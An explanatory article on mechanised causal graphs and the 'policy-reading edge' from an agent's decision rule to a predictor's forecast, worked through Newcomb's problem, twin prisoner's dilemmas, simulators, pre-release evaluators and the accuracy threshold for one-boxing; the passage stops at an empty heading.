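# Predictors that read an AI agent's policy, modelled in mechanised causal graphs

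## What is a mechanised causal graph, and what does it mean to read a policy?

A mechanised causal graph is a diagram of causes and effects with two layers. The lower layer contains the ordinary variables of a situation, such as an agent's action or a forecast of that action. Each of these variables has an extra parent in the upper layer, a node representing the rule or probability distribution that sets the variable's value. AI researchers use these graphs to reason about agents because an agent's way of choosing usually depends on other facts about its situation, and an ordinary causal diagram cannot show this dependence.

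The upper layer matters most when someone predicts an agent's behaviour by examining the agent. People rarely meet anyone who can do this to them reliably. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or weights. Someone who runs a copy of the system in advance can learn what it will do and act on that knowledge first. The prediction then depends on the system's decision rule, even though the system has not yet acted. A mechanised graph represents this dependence with an arrow, the policy-reading edge, from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction.

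### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a philosophy problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor that was right in 99% of past cases has already forecast the choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing.

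| | Forecast: one-box | Forecast: two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yet agents who one-box almost always leave with a million dollars, and agents who two-box almost never do. Much of the dispute over the right choice is about how the forecast depends on the agent, which a causal graph can make precise. Below, D is the agent's action, P is the forecast and U is the agent's utility, which here is its payoff in dollars.

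### Conditioning and intervening

The simplest graph for such a problem is a Bayesian network. It has a node for each variable, arrows that never form a loop, and, for every node, a probability distribution given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying these distributions together gives the joint probability of everything in the graph:

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of Vₙ).

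Arrows in a plain Bayesian network need not represent causation. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all encode the same fact, that A and C are independent once B is known. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) compares such arrows to the construction lines in an architect's plan, which help in drawing the house but are not part of it.

In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows also stand for direct causal influence, so we can use the graph to predict what happens when someone intervenes from outside to set a variable. Setting Y to the value y is written do(Y = y), a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To compute its effect, we remove every arrow into Y, fix Y at y, and keep the distribution of every other node given its parents the same. The factor for Y drops out of the product above. Apart from Y itself, only variables downstream of Y can change.

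Conditioning, by contrast, means observing that Y has the value y and updating one's beliefs about everything else, including Y's causes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a job-market game. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring program sees the worker's education but not their temperament. In one equilibrium, lazy workers never go and hard-working ones go half the time. Someone who observes that a worker went to university can therefore be certain that the worker is hard-working. If someone instead forces a randomly chosen worker to attend, the probability that the worker is hard-working stays at one half.

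Conditioning on education and intervening on it differ in which paths they leave open. A directed path follows the arrows forwards, from education to a job offer to the worker's payoff. A back-door path first goes backwards along an arrow to a cause of the starting node, then continues to another node. An example is education ← temperament → payoff, where temperament affects payoff because studying lowers a lazy worker's payoff more. Conditioning on education leaves both paths open, while the do-operation removes the arrow from temperament to education, so only the directed path remains. Observing a variable in the middle of a path also closes the path, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. In that case the path is already closed, and observing the variable, or something it causes, opens it.

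People often draw decision problems as influence diagrams, with circles for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The decision has no probability distribution until the agent picks one, so the task is to find the way of choosing that maximises expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues use the same shapes for Newcomb's problem, but they also assign probabilities to the decision so they can study what an agent could infer from its own choice.

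### Three graphs of one problem

MacDermott and colleagues build their graph of Newcomb's problem in three steps. The first is an ordinary Bayesian network with the arrows D → P, D → U and P → U. The two arrows into U are causal, because the payoff depends on which boxes the agent takes and on what the predictor put in them. The arrow D → P records only a correlation, since the act comes after the forecast and does not cause it. Reversing the arrow would not make it causal either, because changing the forecast would not change what the agent does.

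Every arrow in the second graph is causal. The graph drops the arrow between D and P and adds a hidden common cause of both, the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box. This explains the predictor's track record without any influence running backwards in time. But it leaves the predisposition rather vague, since it could be a character trait, a habit, or a fact about the agent's upbringing that happens to correlate with one-boxing.

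In the third graph the predisposition gives way to mechanism nodes. D gets a parent Π, the agent's decision rule. P gets a parent Θ, which fixes the probability of each forecast. (U has a mechanism as well, but it plays no part in the analysis and the drawing omits it.) Then comes the policy-reading edge, Π → Θ. The complete set of arrows is

Π → D, Π → Θ, Θ → P, D → U, P → U.

The new arrow means that, with a 99% predictor, Θ is "forecast one-boxing with probability 0.99" if Π is "one-box" and "forecast one-boxing with probability 0.01" if Π is "two-box". D, P and U are the object-level variables, and Π and Θ are the mechanism variables.

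Starting the arrow at the rule instead of the act respects the order of events and also avoids a loop. Suppose both boxes were transparent, so that the agent could see what the predictor had done. The act would then depend on the forecast, and an arrow from the act back to the forecast would close a loop. An agent could also resolve to one-box exactly when the million is missing, which would make every forecast of its act false. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast only part of the rule, which is what the agent would do if it saw a full box. Π determines this regardless of what the agent goes on to see.

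The third graph allows three ways to calculate the value of a choice. We assume that, before any observation, the agent is equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer.

| Operation | Expected payoff, one-box | Expected payoff, two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on D | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Set D from outside | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Set Π from outside | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the first row, the act is evidence about the forecast. It reveals the agent's rule, which in turn reveals what the predictor probably forecast, along the back-door path D ← Π → Θ → P → U. For two-boxing this gives 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. In the second row, the arrow from Π to D is cut, so the act gives no information about the forecast. The box is full with probability one half whichever act the agent chooses, and two-boxing is better by the extra $1,000. A different starting assumption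 about the agent would change both figures in this row by the same amount, leaving the $1,000 gap unchanged. In the third row, the act and the forecast remain connected because Π is upstream of both, and two directed paths lead from Π to the payoff.

The first and third rows agree here, although one treats the act as a symptom and the other changes the rule that produces it. In other problems, the two rows differ. Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists disagree about which row a rational agent should use.

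### What makes a forecast a reading of the policy

An experimenter could set either D or Π. In the action-level intervention, which sets D, the experimenter lets the predictor fill the boxes, then tosses a coin and makes the agent take one box or two depending on the result. MacDermott and colleagues stress that the coin must come from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen the result. The 99% predictor is then right half the time. In the policy-level intervention, which sets Π, the experimenter assigns the agent a rule at random before the predictor examines the agent. A predictor that reads the rule will still be right 99% of the time.

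Some accurate predictors would fail the second test. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) has an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction and none from the act, much like the policy-reading edge, and explains what the arrow requires physically. A predictor might use age, sex and education, which could influence how a person decides, or it might use eye movements, body language and neural activity, which the person's way of deciding could influence. If someone changes the decision theory from outside, the forecast responds only in the second case. A predictor of the first kind keeps forecasting what people of that age and education usually do, and may stop being accurate.

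So a record of 99% accuracy does not show that the policy-reading edge exists, because both predictors could have that record as long as nobody tampers with the agents. The hidden predisposition in the second of the three graphs blurred this distinction, because it could stand for either a fact about upbringing or the decision rule itself. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for an arrow between any two nodes, which is whether the distribution of the second changes when we intervene to change the first and hold every other node fixed. Applied to Π and Θ, the test amounts to swapping the agent's rule and seeing whether the predictor changes.

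The policy-reading edge also departs from a common assumption in causal modelling, that mechanisms are independent of one another. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the assumption with altitude and temperature. The spread of altitudes differs between countries, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature does not change with it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses the term "independent mechanised graph" for a graph that satisfies the assumption, with no arrows among its mechanism nodes. Agents break the assumption because they adapt their rules to their circumstances. A predictor that reads an agent's rule also breaks the assumption, but in the other direction, because the predictor's forecasts adapt to the agent.

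### The rule and the single act

In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule Π is easy to confuse with the decision D. The agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so the rule "one-box" and the act of one-boxing look the same. The difference is clearer in the job-market game, where the worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy and a decision rule has to cover both cases. There are two actions, going to university or not, but four deterministic rules: always go, never go, go only if hard-working, and go only if lazy. Rules may also be random, assigning a probability to each action in each case. One action isn't enough to identify the rule, since a hard-working worker who goes to university may be following "always go" or "go only if hard-working". A firm that knew the rule would know what education reveals about temperament, which it couldn't learn from a single worker's choice.

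An intervention on the rule can therefore have quite different effects from an intervention on the act, even when both put the worker in the same lecture hall. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before agents choose their policies from interventions made after. The earlier interventions act on mechanism nodes, and the other agents know of them when they choose their own rules, while the later ones act on object-level nodes and leave all the rules unchanged.

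Suppose that a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and studying lowers their payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. If the firm knows about the lottery in advance, a degree is no longer evidence of temperament, the hiring program's best rule is to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. Now suppose the same lottery is secret, and the agents are following an equilibrium in which no worker studies and the program rejects graduates but hires everyone else. Workers whom the lottery passes over still get 5. Those it sends to university get no job and lose 1.5 on average, so the expected payoff falls to 1.75. Hammond and colleagues emphasise that the two cases differ in what the agents know when they choose their rules, not in the order of moves within the game.

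Kenton and colleagues use a repeated task to illustrate the difference between changing a mechanism and changing what happens. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. If the mouse repeats the task many times, learning only from earlier episodes, it settles on choosing right.

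A mechanism intervention changes something in every episode. If the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1 from the first episode on, the mouse learns to go left. The graph represents this as an arrow from the mechanism of the payoff to the mouse's decision rule. An object-level intervention changes a single episode after the mouse has finished learning. For example, someone picks the mouse up and puts it down in the left-hand square. Its rule is still "go right" because it has had no chance to adapt.

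The arrow from the payoff's mechanism to the rule can summarise influences that all run forwards in time, even though the payoff comes after the choice. Kenton and colleagues show this by drawing two rounds of a learning program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The program's rule in round two depends on what it chose and earned in round one, and what it earned depended on how rewards worked in that round. Removing the first round's choice and reward from the diagram leaves a direct arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's rule. They then merge the two rounds' copies of each mechanism into a single node. Observing the merged node means observing the mechanism in round two, while intervening on it means setting the mechanism in both rounds.

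The same reading suits a predictor that learns from experience, such as one that plays many rounds of Newcomb's problem and studies the earlier ones. Setting Π to "one-box" makes the agent one-box in every round, and the predictor has learned to expect this by the time its forecasts settle. Setting D to "one-box" changes the act in one late round, after the boxes are full. In effect, this changes the agent's rule for that act without affecting the predictor. Repetition fits less naturally where a predictor inspects source code once and the agent plays once. There, setting Π more plainly means replacing the code before the inspection, and setting D means overriding its output afterwards. The graph is the same in both cases, but anyone who uses it has to specify which operation counts as setting Π. Kenton and colleagues require a definite procedure for measuring and setting every node, including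 mechanism nodes.

### Where the graphs come from

Mechanism nodes are older than their use for predictors. In a 2002 paper on influence diagrams, the statistician Philip Dawid gave each variable in a causal diagram its own parameter node. According to Kenton and colleagues, he acknowledged that these nodes might be linked but did not pursue the idea. Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams to several agents and asked when optimising one decision requires knowing the rule behind another. Their test, which appears in an earlier version of the work (Koller and Milch, 2001), is to give the other decision an additional "dummy" parent whose values are whole probability distributions, and check whether an open path leads from it to the payoffs that matter. The dummy is effectively a mechanism node, but they added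 it only for this test. Hammond and colleagues made such nodes a permanent part of the graph, for chance variables and payoffs as well as decisions, and introduced the symbols Π and Θ. Their paper came out in 2023, but Kenton and colleagues were already building on it in 2022, when they worked out how to find the arrows between mechanisms by experiment. In Hammond and colleagues' definition, those arrows run only into decision rules, as agents adapt to the game and to each other. MacDermott and colleagues added an arrow from a decision rule to the mechanism of a forecast.

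## How should a predictor, a simulator, a copy or an evaluator be drawn?

Definitions of a mechanised graph differ on whether it may contain the policy-reading edge, Π → Θ. Hammond and colleagues allow arrows between mechanisms only when they run into decision rules, so the mechanisms of chance variables and payoffs have no parents and take fixed values that every agent knows. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* keeps the same restriction. The forecast in Newcomb's problem is a chance variable, so these definitions rule out an edge from the agent's policy to the forecast's mechanism.

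One way round this is to treat the predictor as a second agent. The forecast P becomes a decision, Θ becomes the predictor's decision rule, and there may be an arrow from Π to Θ. Hammond and colleagues also require a "rationality relation" for each agent, which lists the rules it might adopt given the other mechanisms. The usual relation is best response. If the predictor earns a fee for each correct forecast, its best response to a one-boxer is to forecast one-boxing every time. Its accuracy is then 100%, so modelling a 99% accurate predictor requires an extra source of error.

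The definition would also allow a relation under which the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.99 for a one-boxer and 0.01 for a two-boxer, because a relation only has to include at least one rule for every case. Hammond and colleagues mention the possibility of agents that randomise, or even minimise their own utility. A modeller can therefore include a code scanner with no goals in a causal game, but must call it a decision-maker.

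Kenton et al. and MacDermott et al. both allow arrows between any two mechanisms, so either can draw the edge directly. They differ on loops. Kenton et al. forbid loops only among object-level variables, while MacDermott et al. define their graph as a causal Bayesian network, which rules out loops everywhere. The difference matters if the agent adapts to the predictor while the predictor reads the agent, because Π and Θ would then each have an arrow into the other. In MacDermott et al.'s graph of Newcomb's problem, nothing points into Π, so this loop does not arise.

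Kenton and colleagues also give an example in which one non-decision mechanism depends on another. A recommender system chooses content to maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If its designers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model. The example has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, except that a machine predicts people's behaviour.

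### Terminal and non-terminal edges

Kenton and colleagues label each arrow between mechanisms to distinguish systems that adapt for the sake of some outcome from systems that merely respond. The label depends on what happens when someone cuts a variable's influence by changing its children's mechanisms so that the children ignore their object-level parents. Any agents learn of the change and can adapt to it.

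An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after someone cuts W's influence on its children.
- V's mechanism stops responding once someone cuts V's influence on its own children.

In the mouse and cheese example, the arrow from the payoff's mechanism to the mouse's rule is terminal, since the payoff has no children to cut. If the mouse's choice had no effect on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to adapt its rule.

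To apply the second test to Π → Θ, suppose someone fixes the agent's payoff at $500 whatever happens, so that the forecast no longer affects anything. A program that scans the agent's code and prints forecasts will still print accurate ones, so the edge fails the test and is non-terminal.

This matters because Kenton and colleagues use the labels to translate mechanised graphs into ordinary game graphs, which have no mechanism nodes. A variable becomes a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. A mechanical predictor's forecast meets neither condition, so it becomes a chance variable without parents. The resulting graph, D → U ← P, is the same as for a game in which someone fills the opaque box by tossing a coin. Translating back cannot restore the lost edge, because the reverse procedure only adds arrows that enter decision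 rules. Kenton and colleagues prove that translating a mechanised graph to a game graph and back recovers the original if, among other conditions, every mechanism with an incoming arrow has at least one terminal incoming arrow.

A predictor may also have a stake in its forecast, such as a fee F that depends on whether P matches D. If someone changes the fee to reward wrong forecasts, the predictor starts making wrong forecasts. The arrow from the fee's mechanism to Θ passes both tests, so P becomes a decision and F a utility. The policy-reading edge is still non-terminal, because the agent's rule matters to the predictor only through the fee, and the predictor would ignore the rule if the fee were constant. But the edge is now preserved in translation, because the reverse procedure draws an arrow into a decision rule from every mechanism that could affect which rule is best, and Π affects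 the fee through D.

The procedure also draws an arrow from Θ to Π, and it assumes that each agent takes the other's rule as given when choosing its own. This excludes an agent that chooses its rule because of what the predictor will do after reading it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one agent's choice affects a second agent's utility and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. The first agent's choice has no causal path to its own utility, but its rule does, because the second agent adapts to that rule. Their algorithm misclassifies the first agent's decision as a chance variable, and they leave open which agents would learn to use such a path.

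### Why the forecast has to depend on the rule

In Transparent Newcomb, both boxes are transparent, so a forecast of the act itself creates the cycle D → P → D. Some versions still keep the original condition that the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will one-box.

The loop causes problems for two of the agent's four deterministic rules. The table below shows which contents of the second box are consistent with a perfect predictor, under the original condition and under a revised one.

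| Agent's rule | Full if the agent will one-box | Full if the agent would one-box on seeing a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full | Full |
| One-box only if the box is full | Full or empty | Full |
| One-box only if the box is empty | Neither | Empty |
| Always two-box | Empty | Empty |

Under the third rule, the predictor is wrong whether it fills the box or leaves it empty, because the agent takes both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing and one box after a forecast of two-boxing. If an agent instead one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty, the predictor is right either way, so the problem description does not determine whether the box is full.

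The contradiction remains even if we drop all talk of causes and stipulate only a statistical regularity, that the box is full in 99% of the cases where agents one-box and empty in 99% of the cases where they two-box. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who one-boxes only when the box is empty falsifies this regularity too. They mention that the philosopher C. J. G. Meacham avoids the contradiction by barring agents from following such rules.

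MacDermott and colleagues' own repair is the revised condition in the table, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit to Gary Drescher. The arrows are now

Π → D, Π → Θ, Θ → P, P → D, D → U, P → U,

and no path returns to its starting point. MacDermott and colleagues generalise this into a principle for setting up such problems, which is that an accurate forecast should depend on the decision rule and never on the decision. A modeller can then combine any dependence of the forecast on the rule with any dependence of the act on the forecast.

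Parfit's hitchhiker has this form without modification. A driver will rescue a traveller dying in the desert only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her $1,000 after they reach the city. If she leaves the traveller behind, the traveller never gets to choose whether to pay, so her prediction can only be about what the traveller would do on arrival.

The repair changes the meaning of the predictor's accuracy, α. Suppose an agent one-boxes only if the box is full, and the predictor mistakenly leaves the box empty. The agent sees this and takes both boxes. In a log of the game, the forecast of two-boxing looks correct, although it was wrong about what the agent would have done with a full box. Past games reveal whether a forecast was right only if the box was full. To check the other forecasts, someone would have to show the same agent a full box or read its rule.

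### A direct edge or a common cause

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with identical source code each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let D′ be the twin's action and Π′ the twin's rule.

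MacDermott and colleagues first draw this problem with a common cause. The source code S has arrows to both Π and Π′, with no arrow between the two rules. Setting Π means changing what the code compiles into on one machine without affecting the other. Yet they draw Newcomb's problem with the direct edge Π → Θ and no source code. This is odd, because they study these problems partly because others can inspect an AI system's code, and a predictor that has read the code is in much the same position as a twin that runs it. They don't argue for treating the two differently. They remark that an informal description of a decision problem often makes it obvious how to set each variable, and count Newcomb's problem among the obvious cases.

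Timing would justify the difference. If the predictor examines the rule that the agent will later run, then replacing the rule before the examination changes the forecast, and the direct edge is correct. If the predictor examines source code that is later turned into the agent's rule by compilation, training or self-modification, then replacing the rule doesn't change the forecast. The correct graph then has a common cause S, with arrows to both Π and Θ.

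The graph for twins also depends on when the agent's rule is set. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play each other at time 4. Setting the agent's rule at time 1 sets the rule of both players, so "cooperate" yields 2 and "defect" yields 1. Setting it at time 3 affects only one player. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1. The twins therefore have a direct edge for interventions at time 1 and a common cause for interventions at time 3, so a modeller has to choose which time the node Π refers to before drawing the graph.

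A forecast can be accurate about an agent's final rule even when that rule has no influence on the forecast. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher has stolen the original source code of a wealthy trading agent. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will do so only if confident that the agent would pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides. The researcher can work out from the stolen code whether the agent will do so, and can therefore forecast the rewritten rule. But the rewrite happens too late to physically affect the code the researcher reads.

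### Physical and logical interventions

A logical-causal model describes the same machines as a physical one but changes what it means to set Π. MacDermott and colleagues' second graph of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma treats Π as the way the source code compiles wherever it runs. Setting Π therefore also changes the twin's rule, so the graph contains Π → Π′. The physical and logical graphs are the same in Newcomb's problem with the direct edge, so the choice between them matters only where the physical graph has a common cause.

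Yudkowsky and Soares draw Newcomb's problem both ways. In their physical graph, the agent's predisposition is a common cause of the act and the forecast. Their logical graph replaces the predisposition with a node for the output of the agent's decision function, and the agent imagines intervening on that node.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the logical node with an example about calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if they differ in design. This doesn't require a shared history, since calculators that humans and aliens had invented independently would agree too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both outputs "subjunctively depend" on the same function. They distinguish this from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color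 of the one in Tokyo. On their view, a good predictor contains a model of the agent's decision function, so its forecast and the agent's act are related in the same way as the two calculators' answers.

Partial copies need more nodes. For an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, Soares and Fallenstein draw arrows into the opponent's action from the agent's algorithm and from a random variable. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) uses "logical nodes" for an opponent whose algorithm is unknown. These nodes represent the modeller's uncertainty about a logical fact, such as what a given algorithm outputs. The opponent's decision has one such parent for each algorithm it might be running, including the agent's own.

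Drawing such a graph for a real situation is much harder. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a modeller would recognise the same algorithm in a different programming language or in deliberately obscured code, and how to handle algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding the problem by having the agent imagine that it runs a different function. But the problem returns because the predictor has modelled the original function, so the agent would also have to imagine every predictor forecasting as if the original behaved like the replacement.

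### Simulators, evaluators and randomness

Suppose the agent's rule is random, so the agent one-boxes with probability q. How well someone can forecast the act depends on what they can read.

- A predictor that knows q exactly and forecasts the likelier act is right with probability max(q, 1 − q).
- A simulator that runs the rule once and forecasts the same result is right with probability q² + (1 − q)².
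- A predictor that also sees the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, can be right every time.

With q = 0.9, these come to 0.9, 0.82 and 1. A simulator that runs the rule three times and predicts the majority result is right about 88% of the time, and more runs bring its accuracy closer to 90%.

The graphs differ too. When the predictor reads q, the graph has the usual edge Π → Θ, and the act and the forecast are independent once we know Π. A simulator adds a simulated action D′ with its own mechanism Π′, and the dependence runs Π → Π′ → D′ → P. In this graph Θ is something like "forecast whatever the simulation did", which is the same for every agent, so there is no arrow from Π to Θ. If the modeller leaves out Π′ and D′, the chance of each forecast varies with the agent's rule, so the graph needs the arrow Π → Θ again. The policy-reading edge can therefore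 summarise a simulation that the graph omits.

If the predictor sees the random seed, the graph needs an object-level arrow from the seed to the forecast. The seed also has an arrow to the act, because it determines what a random rule does, so the act and the forecast are correlated even when we know Π. MacDermott and colleagues suggest representing a random rule as a deterministic one whose agent observes a source of randomness before acting. The seed is then one more observation, and a predictor that knows it forecasts the agent's response to a particular observation, as in the repaired version of Transparent Newcomb.

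An evaluator who tests a system before its release is a simulator that uses the system itself, so D′ is the system's behaviour in the test. If the developers release the tested system unchanged, the graph is the same as for a simulator. If they train it further, the tested rule is an earlier version, which is a common cause of the evaluator's forecast and the released system's rule. In both cases, the evaluator sees how the tested rule responds only to the observations that the tests supply. A simulator has the same limit, and to forecast the agent's act in Transparent Newcomb it has to show the simulated agent a full box.

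### An experiment that would detect the edge

Kenton and colleagues call their test for an arrow "leave-one-out causal discovery". They draw an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first alters the distribution of the second while all the other variables are held fixed, for at least one setting of those variables.

To test the edge Π → Θ, the experimenter could randomly give 100 agents the rule "one-box" and another 100 the rule "two-box" before the predictor examines them. The experimenter then fixes each agent's act and payoff from outside, in a way the predictor cannot foresee, and counts the one-boxing forecasts in each group. Θ is a probability, so one forecast is not enough to estimate it. A predictor that reads the rule with 99% accuracy should forecast one-boxing for about 99 agents in the first group and about 1 in the second. A predictor that relies on age and education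 should forecast one-boxing about equally often in both groups.

Two additions to the experiment would answer the other questions about how to draw the predictor. The first is to repeat it after telling the predictor that its forecasts will affect nothing, which shows whether the predictor reads rules mechanically or for some payoff. The second is to show the predictor one program and have the agent run another, which separates a direct edge from a common cause. If the forecasts follow the program the predictor was shown, a graph that includes the source code S should have the arrow S → Θ and not Π → Θ. A graph that omits S can still contain Π → Θ, provided that setting Π means replacing the program before the predictor sees it.

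The procedure does not work for logical edges. Kenton and colleagues advise making the variables in a graph logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. If Π is the output of an algorithm wherever it runs, nobody can hold a perfect copy's output at "defect" while setting the agent's to "cooperate". An experimenter could replace the code on every machine, but that is a physical intervention on S. It also would not change the output of a predictor that reached the same answer with a different program, as calculators of different designs do. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn the effects of logical interventions from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering logical dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

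| Reader | What it has access to | Arrows | When setting Π affects the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The agent's rule | Π → Θ → P | Before the predictor examines the rule |
| Simulator | Runs of a copy of the rule | Π → Π′ → D′ → P, or Π → Θ → P in summary | Before the simulator copies the rule |
| Copy | The same source code | Physical: S → Π and S → Π′ → D′. Logical: Π → Π′ → D′ | Physical: only before the copying. Logical: at any time |
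| Evaluator | The system's behaviour in tests | As for a simulator if the tested rule goes into use; otherwise the tested rule is a common cause | Before the tests |

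## How does the edge change which policy is best?

When a predictor reads an agent's decision rule, the rule affects the agent's payoff in two ways. It determines what the agent does, and it influences what the predictor forecasts. The value of a policy π has to include both effects, so we define it as the expected utility that results from setting the whole rule from outside:

V(π) = E[U | do(Π = π)].

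Without the policy-reading edge, the only path from Π to U runs through the action D, and V(π) is an average of the values of π's actions. The edge adds the path Π → Θ → P → U, so one policy can be worth more than another even though each of its actions looks worse. A designer who installs π before the predictor reads it will get an average payoff of V(π), whether or not a rational agent should choose by V.

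Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, define a policy's value by conditioning on the policy instead of setting it. The two definitions agree in the graph of Newcomb's problem, where nothing points into Π. They differ if the policy and the forecast share a cause, such as the agent's genes, because setting the policy then leaves the forecast unchanged.

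### The part through the action and the part through the forecast

Let W(π, ρ) be the expected utility of an agent that acts on π when the predictor has read ρ. Normally the predictor reads the rule that the agent uses, so V(π) = W(π, π). If a designer replaces ρ with π, the value changes by

V(π) − V(ρ) = [W(π, ρ) − W(ρ, ρ)] + [W(π, π) − W(π, ρ)].

The first bracket is the gain from acting differently while the forecast stays the same, as if someone had swapped the rule after the predictor read it. The second is the gain from having the predictor read the new rule. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity in performative reinforcement learning, which studies systems whose deployment changes the environment they act in. The paper calls the first bracket the "performance difference term" and the second the "performative shift term".

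Often a single number p describes the policy, such as the probability of one-boxing. If W is smooth, the effect of a small change in p is then a sum of two slopes:

dV/dp = ∂W(p, r)/∂p + ∂W(p, r)/∂r, with both evaluated at r = p.

We can call these the action slope and the forecast slope. The same split appears in work on classifiers that alter the data they later have to classify. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) separates the gradient into a classical term and a performative one. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates the classical term from data collected under the current model, but for the performative term it also needs to estimate how the data would respond to a different model. Similarly, someone who watches only one policy can't learn the forecast slope, because the forecast's mechanism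 never changes.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes with probability p, and that the opaque box holds B if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The transparent box always holds b. The predictor has accuracy α, so it forecasts one-boxing with probability α for a committed one-boxer and 1 − α for a committed two-boxer. For policies in between, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, assume that the probability of a one-boxing forecast rises in a straight line:

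pα + (1 − p)(1 − α) = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent gets B whenever the forecast is one-boxing, and b whenever it takes both boxes. If the predictor has read r and the agent acts on p, this gives

W(p, r) = B[r(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + b(1 − p).

The action slope is −b, because one-boxing more often means giving up the transparent box more often. The forecast slope is B(2α − 1). Setting r = p gives the value of the policy:

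V(p) = B(1 − α) + b + p[B(2α − 1) − b].

This is a straight line in p, so one of the two deterministic policies is always best. One-boxing wins when the forecast slope outweighs the action slope, which happens when

α > 1/2 + b/(2B).

With the standard payoffs the threshold is 0.5005.

| Accuracy α | Value of always one-boxing | Value of always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
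| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Aryal and colleagues use payoffs of 10 and 1, which raise the accuracy threshold to 0.55, where every policy is worth 5.5. They gave a program the payoffs and the accuracy and had it compute the value of each policy in a finite set. The program switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at the threshold.

So a predictor barely more accurate than a coin toss can still change which policy is best, provided that much more money depends on the forecast than on the act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) make this point in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* to argue that problems like Newcomb's are fairly common. Their examples include employers judging whether employees are trustworthy and spouses judging whether their partners are faithful.

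The best policy depends on how much the forecast changes when the agent's policy changes, and accuracy is only a proxy for this. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability f₁ for one-boxers and f₂ for two-boxers, one-boxing is best when f₁ − f₂ > b/B. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody, f₁ − f₂ is zero, so two-boxing is best however accurate the predictor's record is.

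### Newcomblike decision processes

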